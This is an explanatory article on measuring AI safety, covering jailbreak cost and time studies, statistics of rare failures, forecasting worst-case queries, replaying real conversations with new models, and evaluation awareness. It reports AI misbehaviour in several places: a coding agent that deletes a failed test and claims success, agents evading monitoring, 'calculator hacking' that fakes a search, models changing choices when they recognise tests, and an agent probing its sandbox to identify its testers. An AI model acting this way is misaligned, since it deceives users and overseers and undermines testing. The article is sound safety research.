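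The 40-fold increase is real progress, but it compares the times for two different tasks. The expert took about ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the older model, and about seven hours to develop a new attack on the newer one. If the new attack became public, the next attacker might need only minutes against the newer model too, until its developer fixed the weakness.

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. Even for experts, hours are what Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, calls "a pretty rough metric". The comparison also covers biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Other comparisons in the UK AI Security Institute report show how uneven the defences were:

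| Comparison | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

More capable models were not much harder to break in a public competition, where differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. As attackers improve, a measurement of seven hours may go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

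In 2026, The Decoder reported that AISI had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of seven hours, which concerned biology. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked, so the best outside measurement was of safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

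### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of attacks in dollars. The researchers ran the same attacks against four leading models in the week of July 13, 2026. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources, and experts chose another 500 combinations. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

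| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are low for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because so many attacks worked. About 1 in 16 random combinations was universal against Grok 4.5, and about 1 in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert-guided attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the experts had not tailored their choices to either model. The dollar figures assume the attacker picks combinations at random, so a skilled attacker could expect to need far fewer attempts.

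FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing the $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one field, and even the expert-guided search found no universal attack for biology on that model. Both publications, however, report that the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

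The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol call for similar caution. Timm and colleagues left out any method that adjusts an attack in response to what the model does, which makes sense because they wanted to set a minimum standard that every leading model should meet. But much of the danger from a determined attacker comes from adjusting to the defence, and the test covered only attacks that don't adjust. It also counted only universal jailbreaks, and the US government had already shut down access to Fable 5 for a time over an alleged narrow one.

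### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

Less than a week after FAR.AI announced its results, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also co-wrote the leaderboard report.

OpenAI's system card confirms that such jailbreaks existed. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

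FAR.AI's zero successes and AISI's repeated successes are compatible. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI gave them information that ordinary users don't have, including the exact wording of the safety policy and immediate notice of how the classifiers judged each attempt. FAR.AI used prepared attacks and ran them after OpenAI made its pre-launch repairs. Claude Fable 5 may have similar weaknesses that FAR.AI's method could not reveal.

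AISI's access probably lets it bypass safeguards in less time than an outsider would need. But there are more outsiders, and they have no deadline. Nobody has measured how far these advantages offset each other, so a developer can't multiply AISI's hours by some factor to predict how long its safeguards will last in public.

Different kinds of testing effort are not equivalent, so a threshold expressed in hours means little unless the developer also specifies who or what does the testing and what information the testers have. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At first, the best jailbreak from that search let an attacker complete 10% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards on, and further repairs reduced this to zero. AISI still found working universal jailbreaks, often within hours.

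A successful attacker may also get nearly all of the model's ability. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Whether high cost and fast repair are enough

OpenAI can accept that jailbreaks exist and still argue that its models are safe enough to release. Severe harm usually takes many steps, and OpenAI's safeguards obstruct each one. Someone who gets past them once may need to do so again, and repeated attempts can lead the company to restrict or ban the account. When OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it can fix the weakness. If a jailbreak is hard to find and soon stops working, few people will get much use out of it.

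Suppose an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour takes 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer fixes the weakness three days after its first use. The attacker has paid $3,000 for three days of access, or $1,000 a day. That would discourage most people who are merely curious, but a profitable ransomware gang could easily afford it.

Sharing the jailbreak would spread the effort of finding it across more people, but it would also make the developer more likely to notice. A small group that keeps the jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly is a harder problem. The developer may then take much longer than three days to fix the weakness, which gives the group more days of access for the same effort.

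The argument is most convincing for biological weapons, where an attacker may need help over a long period. Sharma and colleagues give a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next. Fixing the jailbreak quickly would partly restore the low odds by forcing the attacker to search for another one midway through the project.

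Developers may have less time to fix a jailbreak when it is used for hacking. If an attacker can break into a company's network in an afternoon, fixing the jailbreak the next morning protects only later victims. OpenAI replies that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that needing a new jailbreak for each exchange would quickly become impractical. This argument is good for narrow jailbreaks but much weaker for the universal ones that AISI found, some of which worked throughout long hacking tasks.

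To fix a jailbreak quickly, a developer also has to find out about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that even those routes are often restrictive. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. A company can discover jailbreaks through its own monitoring, but if it ignores outside reports, it loses an easy source of warnings.

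Fixing one jailbreak, even quickly, may not make the next much harder to find. The best available evidence is AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks even though OpenAI was making repairs between rounds. The published account doesn't give a time for each round, so later jailbreaks may have taken more effort to find, but any increase wasn't enough to stop a skilled team with privileged access.

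None of this helps with open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies that other people hold or stop those people from switching off the classifiers.

An attacker who can't get past one hosted model's safeguards can try another model. In July 2026, someone who failed with Claude Fable 5 could have turned to Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58. Strong safeguards on one model therefore do the most good when less protected rivals can't provide the same help. AISI argues that such safeguards can still delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare, a period it calls an "adaptation buffer". The length of that period depends less on the developer with strong safeguards than on how soon a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak ones.

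## Rare failures and the number of uses

Safeguards can also fail when nobody is attacking them. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 99,999 times and comply once. A released model may receive many millions of requests. Even if its users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, they will see failures too rare to show up in testing.

If a failure has probability p on each use, n uses produce np failures on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It will give one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week.

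The number of failures grows with use even if the failure rate stays the same. A coding assistant that deletes files in 2 of every 1,000 tasks stays under a threshold of 5 per 1,000 however many customers it has. But if customers give it 100 million tasks a year, it deletes files in 200,000 of them. A company that chose its threshold with a small pilot in mind might find that number unacceptable. When even one failure would be a disaster, a threshold expressed as a rate makes sense only if somebody has multiplied it by the expected number of uses.

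Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. The owner of one machine could ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 machines it would cause about one failure a year.

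### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be small enough for the tests to have missed it. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

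p ≈ 3/n

A developer who sees no failures in n tests can rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any such rate a run with no failures would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, but the developer can't conclude that from the tests alone.

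| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To show by this method that a model should be expected to fail at most once after release, a developer needs to run three times as many tests as the model will have uses, with no failures. This is not feasible for a popular model.

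The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test will catch a particular failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million uses, the chance that it appears in a million tests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or just under 10%. About nine times out of ten, the developer would see no such failure, release the model and then get an average of ten failures per 100 million uses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, acknowledge this limit in OpenAI's own method, which reruns past conversations with a new model.

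Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more tests than setting an upper bound on it. A run of 300,000 tests with no failures is enough to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. But if the rate is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). This precision can matter when a developer chooses between models that all look nearly perfect. In the same paper, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracy above 99.9%.

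### Applying the rule to red-team hours

Each hour of red teaming can count as one test if the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour. Invited testers found none in about 3,000 hours of red teaming Anthropic's classifiers, which gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the public's later 3,700 hours would have produced 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average. The public found one, which is consistent with the invited testers' result.

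The two results are consistent with a single constant rate. Together they amount to one success in 6,700 hours, and at that rate the chance of finding nothing in the first 3,000 hours is about 64%. With the higher central estimate of 4,720 hours for the invited test, the bound becomes one success per 1,570 hours, which still allows for more than two successes in the public test.

This calculation is crude because it ignores the differences between the two tests and treats every hour as equally productive. A tester in the twentieth hour builds on the previous nineteen, and one very good tester may achieve more than fifty others. The calculation shows that luck is enough to explain the difference between zero and one, but it can't establish whether luck was the actual cause.

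The bound also depends heavily on how long the testers worked. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which rules out only rates above one per 580 hours. That is a weaker bound than the 2025 test gave, even though the newer system is probably stronger. Even a low bound may allow many successes. If people spend 100,000 hours a year attacking a model, a rate of one per 1,000 hours means 100 universal jailbreaks a year.

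### What the rule assumes

According to Zhao, this kind of calculation requires an unchanged system, a realistic mix of requests, independent tests and a judge who recognises failures. Running more tests reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if any of these conditions isn't met.

It is easy to run tests that aren't independent. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests were 100 prompts, each run 100 times. If failures depend on the prompt rather than on chance, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. In 100 million uses, that would allow up to 3 million failures instead of 30,000.

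Grading errors also weaken the bound. If a grader recognises only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. New types of failure are even harder to detect, because an auditor may need to see several examples before noticing a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new types at once, an audit of about 700,000 conversations could rule out only types more common than roughly 0.003%. The rule of three would have given a bound about seven times lower. At 0.003%, a new type of misbehaviour could still occur about 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

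The mix of requests can change the failure rate even if the model's behaviour on each request stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model will get about 13% of them wrong. If the proportions are reversed, it will get about 41% wrong.

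### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testers often ask each question only once or a few times. Angell and colleagues measured how much this can miss. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They first collected the single answer each model gives to a request when it always picks the most likely next token. Then they let the models choose tokens at random in the usual way and collected 10,000 answers to every request.

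| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would look unsafe even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The models are also much weaker than frontier models, so we can infer little about current products from the percentages. But for many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was clearly small but not zero.

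Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model to make harmful answers common, then counted each harmful answer more or less heavily depending on how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Altering the model required access to its weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

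With this method they could test how much the chance of a harmful answer changes when someone rewords a request without trying to trick the model. It often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the first figure by brute force, but even if it is only roughly right, testers learn very little about other wordings by testing one. Most of the risk may come from a few wordings that a test is unlikely to include.

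### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a test that contains no failures to predict how likely the worst queries are to cause one. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer who measures this for 1,000 queries can see which came closest to causing a failure, even if none did. The method uses those near misses to estimate the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries of the same kind.

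It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the two logarithms spread out probabilities that would otherwise all be crowded near zero. Let S be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

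log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For the score that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so the equation becomes −log n = aψ + b. Solving it gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The formula in their paper has a minus sign before b that doesn't follow from the preceding equation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later study of the method, gives the correct version.

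As an invented example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52.

| One query in | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
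| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.5. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, and even the worst query would fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would fail about once in 60 attempts. With the sign as printed, the forecast failure rate for the worst of 10,000 queries would be above 99% instead of 0.2%, so the method needs the corrected formula.

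### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. That is a serious weakness in a safety test, because the developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

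The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the forecast overestimates the danger more often than it underestimates it. Still, a developer comparing the forecast with a threshold would underestimate the danger in about one case in three.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking, where the average error in the highest probability was 0.05.

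None of the experiments forecast beyond 1,000 times the number of test queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a million-fold extension. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would require the very large test that the method is meant to replace.

The method has already had problems with real requests at a much smaller scale. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, to forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a test set may lack some rare kind of prompt that appears after release, so the fitted line describes only the common kinds. Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they used a single set of instructions to generate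 all their queries about a given substance, which probably made those queries more alike than real ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also built a test to illustrate the problem. They told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it, using especially effective prompts in 0.32% of attempts. A test set of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one of the especially effective prompts, and a set of 891 has about a 94% chance. A better forecasting formula won't help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, so they trained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that such training can also teach a model to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

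*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate rare failures without extending a trend line. The software finds the prompts with the most severe responses, looks nearby for prompts with worse ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method only requires sending prompts and reading replies, and it can work with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the software assembles its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often people will see the behaviour. They used the method to study excessively long and repetitive answers. Applying it to dangerous requests would require a more realistic source of prompts.

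### Why attackers break the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries are independent draws from the same distribution. This is often a reasonable approximation for ordinary users, who aren't trying to make the model fail. An attacker writes queries to make it fail, and can use each reply to choose the next one.

In the invented example, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.002. For someone who sends it once, the risk is small. An attacker who has seen it work can send it another 1,000 times and will have almost a 90% chance of at least one more success. Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can raise the probability by orders of magnitude. By keeping the changes that help, the attacker moves towards the most dangerous queries much faster than random sampling would. After a few rounds, the queries no longer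 resemble the ones in the test, so the fitted line can't be used to predict their risk.

Sharing a successful query also makes it more common. Before release, perhaps only one user in a million would have typed it, but once an attacker posts it online, thousands may send it in a day. The developer's estimate of its frequency is then much too low, even though its elicitation probability hasn't changed.

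Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. Their forecast estimates what someone could find by sending random queries from the test distribution. An attacker who learns from each reply can probably do better, so a deliberate attack could succeed more often than even an accurate forecast predicts.

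## Ordinary use and models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently with ordinary users than it did with testers, either because the test questions were unlike what people really ask or because the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour in response. The first problem arose with the coding assistant, which its developer tested only on ten-minute tasks. More realistic questions solve that problem, but they solve the second only if the model can no longer tell a test from ordinary use.

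### Tests built from hard cases

Developers deliberately fill safety tests with difficult requests. OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hate. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 38 per 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which is about 400 times lower.

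Hard prompts are a good way to find weaknesses, because a tester might otherwise read thousands of harmless exchanges before finding one bad answer. But they don't show how often a weakness will matter in ordinary use, and they may not show whether a new model is better than the old one. When GPT-5.1 succeeded GPT-5, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Perhaps the new model did worse on the unusual requests that earlier models had failed and better on common ones.

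Developers can also base tests on real failures. After several incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI says improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and that a useful test should match the mix and length of real tasks.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

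Williams and colleagues went further and took the test questions directly from real use. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
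4. Have an AI grader count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

For example, someone might spend six messages planning a diet with GPT-5.2 and then ask for a study that supports one of its claims. The researchers keep the conversation through that request, discard GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The grader then checks whether GPT-5.4 invented the study.

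Nobody has to invent the requests, and they occur in the same proportions as in ordinary use. The method also produces a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, which is rare in safety testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now includes it among the company's regular methods.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools.

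### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, which allows 27 comparisons across three changes of model. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Four of the 13 show how the methods differ:

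| Change of model and category | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |

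The gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is fair, since a test that always gives zero is no help, but without extremism the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The 13 cases also leave out small changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be small. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

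The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, usually to within a factor of two to five. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, a pattern the previous model's rates would also show.

Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to those of GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was often accurate. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when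 a developer most needs a warning.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before any member looked at the real results. The researchers couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but those forecasts came too late to inform the release.

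If the simulation and Challenging Prompts were equally good, chance would give the simulation an advantage as large as the one in March about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected errors they found after seeing the results. They say the corrected figure should not count as confirmation. Only the March forecasts were available when OpenAI decided to release the model, and they are inconclusive.

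### The worst miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a threshold of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release, but its rate after release would have been more than three times the threshold.

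To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the requests were the same, any large difference had to come from the test setup. The setup explained most of the biggest errors, and with a perfect copy of the real product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect one particular mismatch and have since fixed it, which is encouraging, but a developer may discover the next mismatch only in the same way, by comparing the forecast with what happened after release.

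The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the audit identified it, so OpenAI could have known about the problem in advance. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and no audit of this kind can find a failure too rare to appear in the sample.

Misbehaviour rates also drifted while a model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more over that period than between one model and the next, though product updates may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

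### The conversations left out

The main forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. They leave out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and users who don't allow OpenAI to improve its models with their conversations. They also exclude the coding tool Codex and software that other companies build on the models. The simulation produces one reply per conversation because more replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

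These exclusions remove much of the work in which a model acts instead of just answering. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

In a separate experiment, they used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.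 The simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws the two shared. Even so, the result suggests that realistic tests of agents are possible, at least for a company that has kept such detailed records.

Independent evidence suggests that misbehaviour in real coding sessions is worth forecasting. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A rate of 2%, or 2,000 per 100,000, is far above the rates in OpenAI's study, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a coding session contains many steps and the studies used different graders.

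Outside evaluators could run their own simulations if they had conversations to replay, but OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share private ones. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public set of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

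Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For categories such as deception, the average error was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With public data, an outsider might notice that a company's forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, but probably wouldn't notice if it was wrong by a factor of two.

### Telling, saying and acting

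Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say that it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Evaluation awareness makes a threshold result unreliable only if it changes how the model acts.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by giving it finished conversations and asking which each one was. They also searched the model's written reasoning for unprompted statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

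| Measure, for GPT-5.2 | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The standard tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

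When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every standard test, but it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of alignment tests. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model mistook a test for real use just because it didn't mention being tested. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score also doesn't mean that it checks for tests whenever it works, since the researchers had asked it to identify them.

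Changing the format of the questions may not stop agents from recognising a test, because they can inspect their environment. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

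### Test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure alone does not show whether the model behaved differently in those runs.

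Anthropic's figure for the same model comes closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behaviour. The company audits its models by having an investigator examine their internal activity as well as their words. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

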